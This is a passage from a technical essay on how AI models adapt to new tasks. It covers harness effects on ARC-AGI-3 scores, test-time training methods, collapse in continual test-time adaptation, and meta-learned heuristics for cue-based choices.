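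OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of one public game. By the later levels, a model may therefore have lost its observations of the earlier ones, even though the games are designed to make it combine what it learned in them. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

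Both changes affect only the data and conclusions available in the context, not the weights. In the box example, an agent that forgot the first trial would have to search again, however good its search procedure was. The low scores in the standard harness are therefore at least partly due to a good learner lacking access to the evidence it had gathered.

ARC Prize's results for different levels of reasoning effort support this reading.

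| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning hardly changed the score with the adapter but made a large difference in the standard harness, perhaps because the model used it there to reconstruct what it had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so the summaries of earlier play probably explain much of the gain.

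Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Astra's 99.9% should not be credited to the harness alone. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness for three public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. The Duke harness contained strategies that suited only some games, whereas the adapter's features are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet makes the same distinction. He accepts settings that are available to all API users and were not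 developed for the benchmark, but not software that contains knowledge of its format. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still misleading because the two models played under different conditions.

### Adaptation within a game, or practice on similar games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Random play would not achieve this, since the developers aimed for levels that it solves less than once in 10,000 attempts. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

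The records of play also show Astra building up an account of each game. Its notes tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra began one maze game by writing a navigation program. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The maze game is public, so Astra's training data may have included something about it, but a model merely recalling a solution would have little need to check its predictions.

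This is good evidence of adaptation within a game, but there is weaker evidence about how far the ability extends, which depends on what the model practised beforehand. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

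Stating the rules before the first move is an unusually pure case of recognition, because the model had no evidence yet from its own actions. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reached a similar view from theory. It showed that if pretraining data come from a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with fixed weights can learn those tasks efficiently from examples, though it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it.

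Practice on similar games would not undermine premise 2. The argument supports training on many environments, and a model that learned from such practice how to explore new games would be an example of meta-learning. But such practice does matter for premise 3. Even if the model has never played a private game, the game's mechanics may lie well within the range of games that a laboratory generated for training. The foundation cannot rule this out by making its private games differ from its public ones, because it has not seen the training data.

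A result for an older model suggests that practice does not fully explain the rise in scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark at release, but it needed 29 steps per level on the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The model was already available when the full benchmark came out, so its developers had less opportunity to train for it, although ARC Prize had released three games as a preview in 2025. Five games are a small sample, and the text versions leave out some of the spatial logic. Even so, the result suggests that the first scores understated how well models could infer unfamiliar rules, and that the rise since March overstates how much this ability has improved.

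### Unfamiliar rules that stay the same

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It also notes that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Because its rules are fixed, an ARC-AGI-3 game is a stable problem in Gigerenzer's terms. Everything the player needs to know is hidden at first, but what the player learns on one level usually stays true on the next. Astra's success challenges the part of the stable-world principle that concerns plentiful data, because the model needed only about half as many moves as people did. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The games don't test whether a model can cope when the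 world changes.

Fixed rules may also favour a kind of memory that would be less useful in a changing world. When rules never change, a summary of past conclusions can become incomplete but not out of date. If a key that had always moved a block left began to move it right, the summary would mislead the model until it detected the mismatch. Ye's experiment with tools that stopped working without notice is closer to this situation. A version of ARC-AGI-3 that changed a rule halfway through a game would test adaptation both to unfamiliar rules and to change.

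## Changing the weights at test time

The systems discussed so far keep their weights fixed while in use. Test-time training instead updates some of a model's weights on data available at test time, before or while the model predicts. This could make premise 3 apply more widely. For example, a Bayesian predictor that has ruled out slopes above 1 cannot learn a slope of 5 from its context, but a program that fits y = wx by gradient descent, starting from w = 0, will reach 5 whatever slopes occurred in training.

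Test-time training updates the weights based on the case at hand, and the update often lasts only for that case. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, but developers do it in advance, on a prepared data set, and use the result for all later inputs. In-context learning changes only the values the network computes from its input, and a new conversation erases the effect. Longer reasoning also leaves the weights unchanged, because the model's intermediate text becomes part of its context.

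### A practice task on the test image

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. A test image has no label, so there is no classification error to reduce. They instead used a task that needs no label, recognising how far a program had rotated the image (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees).

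1. During training, the network learns both to classify objects and to recognise rotations. The two tasks share the early layers and have separate later ones.
2. At test time, the program makes cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the single test image. Ten gradient steps then adjust the shared layers to recognise the rotations better.
3. The network classifies the image with the adjusted layers and then goes back to its old weights.

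The second step does not use object classes, so there is no obvious reason for it to improve classification. Let g be the gradient of the rotation loss with respect to the shared weights, and h the gradient of the classification loss. A small step of size η against g changes the classification loss by about −η g · h. The step therefore helps if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and Sun and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for a simplified model. Nobody can check this condition for a given test image, because h depends on the unknown label.

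They tested the method on 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, none of which they had used in training. It made fewer errors on every kind than the same network with fixed weights. On video frames, average accuracy over seven classes rose from 42.4% to 45.2%. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but it did not change on aeroplanes or cars. The researchers think rotation is a more meaningful task for dogs and ships, since an aeroplane, for instance, can appear at almost any angle.

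Later methods skip the special preparation in step 1. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that they work on off-the-shelf models but have to rely on less dependable signals. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared many of them on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Methods that adjust only the layers that rescale the network's internal values did well on corrupted images but less well on images that differed in style or subject. No method was best for every kind of shift, so a method's success on foggy images is weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar kinds of object.

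### Practice on a puzzle's own examples

The first ARC benchmark consists of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids that follow one hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, had a language model practise on these pairs before answering. For a puzzle with pairs A, B and C, the procedure is as follows:

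1. Hold out each pair in turn. The model receives A and B as examples and predicts the output of C, then does the same with B held out, and then with A held out.
2. Multiply these practice puzzles by shuffling the examples, flipping and rotating the grids, and swapping colours, up to a limit of 250.
3. Take a small number of gradient steps on a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network. Each puzzle gets its own adapter.
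4. Predict the answer for several flipped or rotated versions of the puzzle, undo the flips and rotations, and choose the final answers by vote.

The practice puzzles have the same format as the real one, so the gradient steps train the model to use examples of this rule. In a test on 80 puzzles, a one-billion-parameter model solved about six times as many with the full procedure as it did without test-time training. Compared with the full procedure, it solved 38% fewer when trained on each pair separately, with no other pairs in the context, and 55% fewer when trained without the flips, rotations and colour swaps.

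On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 18.3% to 47.1%, although this gain includes the benefit of voting. With another team's fine-tuned model, the procedure reached 53.0%. Adding that team's program-writing system raised the score to about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The same combination scored 47.5% on the benchmark's semi-private puzzles.

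Newer models have surpassed these scores. In the same paper's comparison, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 82.8% on the public puzzles. In ARC Prize's July 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on this first benchmark. General models can now solve nearly all of these puzzles, apparently without separate weights for each one. But ARC Prize suspects that recent training data contained a lot of ARC material, so the later scores do not show that context alone would have been enough when the puzzles were new.

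Akyürek and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on artificial puzzles of the same kind, so the puzzles in 2024 were not entirely new to it either. They skipped this preparation for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks in text. With ten examples in the context, the model scored 50.5%. Adding test-time training on the same examples, while keeping them in the context, raised the score to 57.8%. Training on the examples as separate input-output pairs gave only 51.5%, so learning the answer format probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

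Both versions received the same examples, so the model had not extracted everything it could from its context. Test-time training raised accuracy by 20 points or more on some tasks with clear structural rules, such as matching brackets, but lowered it from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions. The researchers suggest that test-time training does little for tasks that need step-by-step computation.

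### Attention as a gradient step

Researchers also use the name "test-time training" for a kind of network layer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers whose memory is itself a small model, which learns by gradient descent as the text comes in. In the simplest version, the memory is a matrix W. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and W has to predict the value from the key. The loss is ‖Wk − v‖², and its gradient is

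2(Wk − v)kᵀ.

Suppose W starts at zero, and the layer computes the gradient for every token at that starting point. Then Wk is zero, so each token's gradient is −2vkᵀ. Adding these up and taking one step of size 1/2 in the opposite direction gives

W = Σ vkᵀ.

For a query q, the layer's output is Wq = Σ v(k · q). Linear attention stores the same running sum, W, and computes the same output. Sun and colleagues also show that ordinary attention matches a learner that keeps every key and value and predicts with a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys are most similar to the query.

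The distinction between context and weights is therefore partly a matter of convention. A frozen model with linear attention learns in context, but the same computation can also be described as training a small weight matrix for one step. More informative distinctions are how much the memory can hold, which loss updates it, and whether the changes persist after the test case.

The derivation also shows how such a memory can forget. If the layer computes each gradient at the current W instead of at zero, the update becomes

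new W = W + 2η(v − Wk)kᵀ,

which corrects only the error that remains. In the earlier example where x is always 1, this is new w = w + 2η(y − w), or exponential smoothing with K = 2η. For values of y rising from 1.0 to 1.8, a step size of 0.25 gives a final estimate of 1.58, compared with 1.4 for the plain average. When keys differ, a new example mostly overwrites what the memory held for similar keys, so the forgetting is more selective than a uniform discount.

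More frequent updates also helped on real text. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters in which gradients were recomputed from the current weights every 16 tokens, instead of all being computed at the starting weights. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with log loss, from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single change they made.

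*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) extends the equivalence to memories that are multilayer nonlinear networks, showing that they compute a generalised form of linear attention. It also disputes the common view that these memories work by storing values and looking them up.

### Starting weights trained for updating

A memory of this kind can start from learned values instead of zero. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained the starting weights of a whole language model so that it would learn well from the text it processes. The model attends only to the latest 8,000 or so tokens. After about every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers with a gradient step on its next-token loss. Through these updates, text that has left the attention window can still affect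 predictions.

Standard training looks for starting weights W₀ that predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues instead look for weights that predict well after the updates. With a single update, they minimise

ℓ₂(W₀ − η∇ℓ₁(W₀)),

where ℓ₁ is the loss on an earlier stretch of text and ℓ₂ the loss on a later one. This requires gradients of gradients. In a small transformer without attention, updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, whereas updates from the specially trained weights made the model almost as good as one with full attention. Gradient descent is a general method, then, but how much this model gained from it depended on meta-learning, and so on the training text.

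Their models with three billion parameters had a lower average loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model also ran 2.7 times faster, because its compute per token does not grow with the context. However, most of its advantage came from tokens early in the text, before it had much to learn from, so the lower loss is weak evidence that it adapted to a particular document. The model was also bad at exact recall. It found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

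Researchers in 2026 have tried to add such updates to existing language models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates a subset of the model's own weights one chunk of text at a time, which makes the computation more efficient. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a formula instead of repeated gradient steps to write information from the prompt into a small extra set of weights before the model starts its answer. Both approaches require additional training. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), papers on methods that train a model to use its own updates report better retrieval after tens of billions of training tokens.

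That paper studies updates without such preparation, in open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. It cites earlier work in which a model that updated its weights performed as well with a 512-token context as a fixed model did with 2,048 tokens. This suggests that updates can partly replace a longer context. But writing new facts into the weights by gradient descent can also disrupt the format of a model's answers or harm its reasoning.

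### What no prompt can do

Even if the line between context and weights is partly conventional, a given pretrained model can do things after a change to its weights that no prompt can make it do. The example from Genewein and colleagues was a predictor trained on coins of every bias, which no prompt can make ideal for the bag with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Its formula shows why. It forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), and a prompt of a heads and b tails changes this to

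(heads + a + 1) / (tosses + a + b + 2).

After 11 heads and 10 tails, the ideal forecast for the bag is 0.68, but the predictor gives 0.52 without a prompt. A prompt with extra heads would raise this forecast, but it would also raise the forecast after 10 heads and 11 tails, where the ideal is 0.32. The prompt can only shift the counts, while the new task requires a different rule for turning counts into forecasts.

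Genewein and colleagues checked this on small transformers and LSTMs. They even allowed soft prompts, which are trained input vectors that need not correspond to any real token. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, which no sequence of six real tosses could do. For the two-coin bag, no prompt reached the optimum, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights did reach it, as did tuning a LoRA adapter in the transformer.

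However, those weight changes used 256,000 sequences from the new bag. They show that training can find suitable weights nearby, but not that a few examples at test time would be enough.

The limit that bears more directly on premise 3 is that a Bayesian predictor cannot infer a task it has ruled out. The coin experiments did not test this. The researchers apply the limit to tasks that require behaviour unlike that needed for any training task, and note that these tasks are hard to identify for large language models.

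*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a similar limit for a transformer with particular fixed weights. It constructs a data set of two examples that no prompt, however long, can make the model reproduce. Adjusting the weights in the layers that process each position separately is enough to make the model reproduce both examples.

### Gains without any shift

Test-time training may improve a model's performance even when the test case contains nothing new to it. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) give an explanation in *Specialization after Generalization*. A model may be too small to handle every concept well at once, and test-time training lets it specialise temporarily in the few concepts that the test case needs.

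They picture each input as a combination of a few active concepts out of a very large number, such as "striped" or "metallic". The correct answer is a weighted sum of the active concepts. The model has fewer internal features than there are concepts, so different concepts have to share features. They make three assumptions:

- Inputs with similar features also have similar concepts.
- Among the neighbours of a test input, a few concepts are enough to determine the answer.
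- Training on those neighbours finds a solution that uses only a few concepts, even if nothing explicitly requires it.

Under these assumptions, the squared error after training on k neighbours grows at most in proportion to

σ² s log(d/s) / k,

where σ² measures the noise in the labels, s is the number of concepts active at once and d the total number of concepts. With 16 active concepts, doubling the total from 4,096 to 8,192 raises this quantity by only 12.5%. For comparison, they construct an example in which a single model for all inputs has an average error of 1 − m/d, where m is the number of features. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts the error is 0.875, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The contrast is suggestive, but the second result comes from one constructed example.

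To test the assumptions, Hübotter and colleagues used ImageNet, which contains 1,000 classes of labelled photographs. CLIP represented each photograph as 512 numbers, and an auxiliary network converted these into 4,096 candidate concepts, 16 of them active per image. For each test image, the researchers trained a small classifier on its 50 nearest training images. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.6%. When they forced the classifier to select concepts, it kept about 40 of the roughly 180 active among the neighbours and was just as accurate. The two versions made the same prediction in about 89% of cases, which supports the third assumption reasonably well.

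The classifiers had specialised. In a related experiment, local training raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4%, but ten of the local classifiers averaged 77.0% when applied to the whole test set. On handwritten digits, local training raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%, but locally trained classifiers scored 36.4% on the whole test set. All the extra training used data from the original training set.

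The advantage shrank as models grew, as the theory predicts, both for images and for language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It widened slightly with more training data, perhaps because larger data sets contain closer neighbours. The language models took one gradient step on each of 50 similar passages before predicting a test passage. If the passages are of similar length, this takes at least as much compute as a hundred forward passes through the model. Adapting a model with 0.5 billion parameters would then take more compute than a single forward pass through one with 32 billion, even without the search for neighbours.

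### Which gains count as adaptation to novelty

One control for the specialisation account is to apply the same updates to familiar data. If the gain is just as large there, it does not come from adapting to anything new. A version of Sun and colleagues' method that carried its updates over from image to image more than tripled accuracy on many ImageNet corruptions, but lost 0.1 points on clean images. The single-image version lowered the error on clean images from a smaller data set only from 8.1% to 7.9%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on the shift, although the shift changed the quality of the images and not the objects in them.

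The ARC results are less clear because they include no similar comparison with familiar puzzles. Smaller models caught up with larger ones after test-time training, which limited capacity could explain as well as novelty could. The 47.5% score on semi-private puzzles is good evidence that the whole system could solve puzzles its developers had not seen, but those puzzles have no score without test-time training for comparison. BIG-Bench Hard was public before the experiments, so the gain there is better evidence of how well the model used its ten examples than of how it handles unfamiliar tasks. The lower losses on long texts are not evidence of adaptation to novelty, because the test books came from the same collection as the training books.

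The ARC procedure, which holds out each pair in turn and shuffles the rest, also assumes that one rule produced all the pairs in a puzzle. If the rule changed after the third of six pairs, the practice puzzles would mix two rules, and the shuffling would remove the order that could have revealed the change.

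## Continual adaptation on a changing stream of data

Many of the methods in the previous section restore the old weights after each test case. A camera on a moving car, however, produces a continuous stream of images, and a model that processes them could keep learning from one image to the next. Researchers call this continual test-time adaptation. It has two main risks. The images have no labels, so many methods train the model on its own predictions, and a wrong prediction can push the weights towards more errors of the same kind. An update that helps in fog may also erase something the model will need in clear weather.

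### How confidence can lead to collapse

Entropy minimisation is a common way to learn without labels. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally likely classes, 0.47 bits for a 90% to 10% split and 0 for a certain prediction. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) took a gradient step on each batch of test images to lower the entropy of the predictions. They adjusted only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of its parameters.

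Tent adapts a network to make its predictions more confident, because more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. On photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a network that only re-estimated the means and variances in its normalization layers. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

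A single prediction can reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the top class, even if that class is wrong. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by adjusting only parameters that a whole batch shares, but sharing is not always enough. Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a score s and computes the probability of "cat" as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)).

The shift b is the same for every photograph, starts at 0 and is the only number that can change. A batch contains one cat, with p = 0.8, and one dog, with p = 0.4, so both answers are right at first. A gradient step to lower the total entropy changes b in proportion to

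Σ (s + b) p(1 − p).

The cat contributes 0.22 to this sum and the dog −0.10, so b rises, and it keeps rising in later steps.

| Shift b | Probability of "cat" for the cat | Probability of "cat" for the dog | Total entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Once b passes 0.41, the classifier labels both animals as cats, and further steps increase its confidence. If the two predictions had started out equally confident, at 0.8 and 0.2, their effects would have cancelled, but any small imbalance would have grown. If both had started above about 82% confidence, a small imbalance would have shrunk. Real networks adjust far more than one number, but the example suggests that collapse is more likely when the model's confidence is low, which is also when adaptation is most needed.

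Collapse often follows an initial improvement. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed from the adaptation data every image that the model had initially classified correctly. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing, so the early gain does not depend on reinforcing correct answers. They found that entropy minimisation groups the network's internal representations of the images into tighter clusters. Accuracy rises while these clusters stay close to the representations of the training images, then falls as they drift away after many steps. The clusters became better defined in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so a model's accuracy may be falling even as its clusters become better defined.

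### Training on the last 1.6 seconds of video

A model can avoid learning from its own guesses if the stream supplies the right answers. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) has a model practice by reconstructing video frames with 80% of each frame hidden, so the targets are real pixels. The model is first trained on still images. Then, for each new video frame, it takes one gradient step on a sample from the latest 16 frames (1.6 seconds of video) before making its prediction. The updated weights carry over to the next frame.

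They tested the method on colouring black-and-white film and on three kinds of segmentation, or marking the regions of an image. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel with a class, instance segmentation separates individual objects, and panoptic segmentation does both. The table gives the segmentation scores, where higher is better. The first two columns come from three five-minute videos that resemble what a person sees while walking around, and the last column comes from driving videos.

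| Training at test time | Instance | Panoptic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| Current frame only, then reset | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 |
| Whole video, before predicting | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 |
| Recent frames, no reset | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 |

Training on recent frames beat training on the whole video, although the whole video contained strictly more information and the researchers chose the stopping point for whole-video training by its actual test score. When they shuffled the frames of the driving videos, training on "recent" frames did worse than no training at all, so its advantage depends on neighbouring frames being similar. Earlier experiments had favoured training on as much of the stream as possible, but in those streams the same artificial corruption affected every image.

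Memory explains only part of the gains, however. In instance segmentation, training on the current frame alone produced 18.7 of the 20.9 points gained, whereas in the driving videos the entire gain came from memory. The method is also slow. It takes 4.1 seconds per frame instead of 1.8, and the video has ten frames per second.

Wang and colleagues explain the value of a short memory as a trade-off between bias and variance. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that training on the last k frames gives an expected excess loss of at most

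(k²β²η² + σ²/k) / 2α.

Here η bounds how much consecutive frames differ, β measures how sensitive the loss is to such differences, α describes the curvature of the loss, and σ² is the noise from using reconstruction as a substitute for the real task. The first term is the bias from frames that are no longer relevant, and the second is the variance from having too few frames. For example, if the camera has just entered a lecture hall, a frame from one second ago helps, but one from twenty seconds ago shows a different place.

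The bound is lowest at k = (σ²/(2β²η²))^(1/3). The paper leaves out the 2, which makes its window 26% longer. If the scene changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. As with the daily polls, the best memory length balances noise against drift. But nobody knows σ, β and η for a real video, so the formula can't be used to choose the window.

### Resetting every 1,000 steps

Each model was reset to its original weights before each of these videos, so none adapted for more than a few minutes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested much longer streams. Its benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each ImageNet photograph and, over the stream, gradually strengthens one while weakening the other, as when fog turns to rain. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. The difficulty stays constant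 within a run, at a level where an unadapted network gets about 34%, 17% or 2% of the images right. The 27 runs also vary in the order and speed of the changes.

They defined collapse as accuracy below that of the original, unadapted model. RDumb, their own method, minimises entropy after filtering out uncertain or repetitive predictions, and resets to the original weights every 1,000 steps (64,000 images). EATA uses the same kind of filter but penalises moving the weights away from their original values instead of resetting them. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step.

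| Method | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Re-estimated normalisation only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% | 28.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 19.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 37.9% |

Resetting works well here because the model adapts quickly. In separate tests, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A model that resets every 1,000 steps therefore spends most of its time near its best accuracy.

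Periodic resets limit the damage but do not guarantee an improvement. Press and colleagues tested RDumb with nine architectures, and with one of them, a Swin transformer, it scored 8.0% on the hard streams, compared with 9.3% without adaptation. The benchmark also suits resetting because only the image quality changes, so the original weights remain a good starting point. If the classes changed permanently, each reset would restore outdated knowledge.

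### Saving what a reset would erase

A full reset is wasteful if old conditions return. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated four severe corruptions 20 times. Accuracy with periodic resets was 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last, while accuracy with their method rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

The method averages the model's outputs over each batch to decide when to reset. Given varied photographs, a healthy model spreads this average over many classes, while a collapsing model concentrates it on a few. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the excess is larger. It also pulls weights that mattered for earlier conditions back towards their earlier values.

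On the hard CCC streams, this raised accuracy to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets and 12.5% for the same underlying method with no resets. Lim and colleagues also tried streams in which each corruption lasted a random length of time. On a hard stream like this, periodic resets did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%), while their method reached 21.6%.

Another popular safeguard uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are an exponentially smoothed average of the student's, with discount factor β per step. At the usual β of 0.999, the original weights lose half their influence on the teacher in 693 steps. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaging often only delays collapse, because the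 student's errors eventually reach the teacher and then pass back to the student through its predictions. In a simple version, accuracy was 27.3% on the standard sequence of corruptions but 7.9% when the sequence repeated 20 times. With a frozen teacher (β = 1), accuracy was 28.8% on the standard sequence and 31.3% on the repeated one.

In 40 long tests of four established methods, accuracy was at least one point below that of the unadapted model in 21 tests with the averaged teacher, but in only three with the frozen teacher. But freezing the teacher can also prevent useful learning. On one long stream, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. RDumb remains competitive in these newer tests. Its average accuracy of 53.3% was the highest of all the methods with batches of 64 images, though several others did better with batches of ten.

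### Language models that rewrite their own weights

A language model that trains on incoming text uses the actual words in that text as its targets, so it can avoid reinforcing its own mistakes as long as it doesn't train on text it wrote. It can still forget what it learned earlier. In an experiment from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model updated its weights for four tasks in sequence, and its recall on the first task fell from 50.9% to 15.7% by the end.

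*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its network to write each new text. The reward favors acquiring the new material and penalizes forgetting the old. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts one at a time and checks whether the earlier facts remain usable. It compares this model with the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt, which is a useful comparison for such methods.

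All three papers treat forgetting as undesirable, which makes sense if the old material is still true. But if the third fact in a stream names a prime minister and the seventeenth names her successor, the model should stop naming her as the current prime minister. *In-Cell Learning* explicitly states that its experiment measures how updates interfere with one another, not distribution shift. A benchmark for a changing world would have to reward a model for keeping facts that are still true and replacing those that are outdated.

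### Who sets the rate of forgetting

A 16-frame window and a reset every 1,000 steps are frugal heuristics, but someone has to choose the numbers. Wang and colleagues chose their window on a separate set of driving videos and kept it for the walking videos, where a longer window would have worked better. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval on four kinds of corruption that do not appear in the main tests. Any interval from 500 to 2,000 steps gave an accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7% on those corruptions, so the exact choice within that range mattered little. Both numbers come from past data, and they suit new data only if the new data change at a similar speed.

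The best rate can also depend on how long the stream lasts. Sójka and colleagues found that a very slow teacher, with β = 0.9999, beat a frozen one when CoTTA went through the corruptions 20 times, but did far worse than the frozen one at 100. Tuning β on the shorter stream would therefore have selected a model that later fails. Freezing the teacher removes the need to choose a rate, but it also prevents the teacher from adapting.

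Lim and colleagues' system times its own resets, but they still had to choose its initial threshold, the minimum share of layers to reset, and how fast the running average can change. They tuned these settings on 5% of one held-out stream from the hard CCC benchmark, where their gains were largest. However, the same settings also worked on other datasets.

Without labels, the system cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a batch that really does contain mostly dogs, but it does not need to detect collapse accurately. In one experiment, lowering the threshold for a reset caused more unnecessary resets, yet accuracy improved. Some of the benefit may therefore come from frequent partial resets rather than from resetting at the right moment.

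## Whether in-context learning adapts as frugal heuristics do

The windows and reset intervals in the previous section are frugal rules that engineers add to a complex model. Some psychologists think meta-learning can produce frugal rules without anyone designing them. They have tested this mainly on choices between two options, the task for which psychologists developed the best-known heuristics.

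### Choosing a film

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone choosing between two films. Film A has a higher rating on a website they trust. Film B has a director they know and has won an Oscar. Each of these facts is a cue. A cue's validity is how often it pointed to the better option in past comparisons where it favoured one of the two. Suppose the person has 20 such comparisons for each cue.

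| Cue | Favours | Right in the past | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Known director | B | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| Oscar | B | 13 of 20 | 0.65 |

Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the options, and follows it. Here it chooses A without looking at the director or the Oscar. Equal weighting, also called tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses B by two to one.

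A statistician might instead weight the cues with naive Bayes, which treats them as independent and multiplies their odds. The rating gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the other two cues together give 7/3 × 13/7, or 4.33 to 1, for B, so B wins narrowly. If the rating had been right in 17 of 20 comparisons instead of 16, its odds would be 5.67 to 1 and A would win, but neither heuristic would change its choice.

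### Accepting bias to avoid variance

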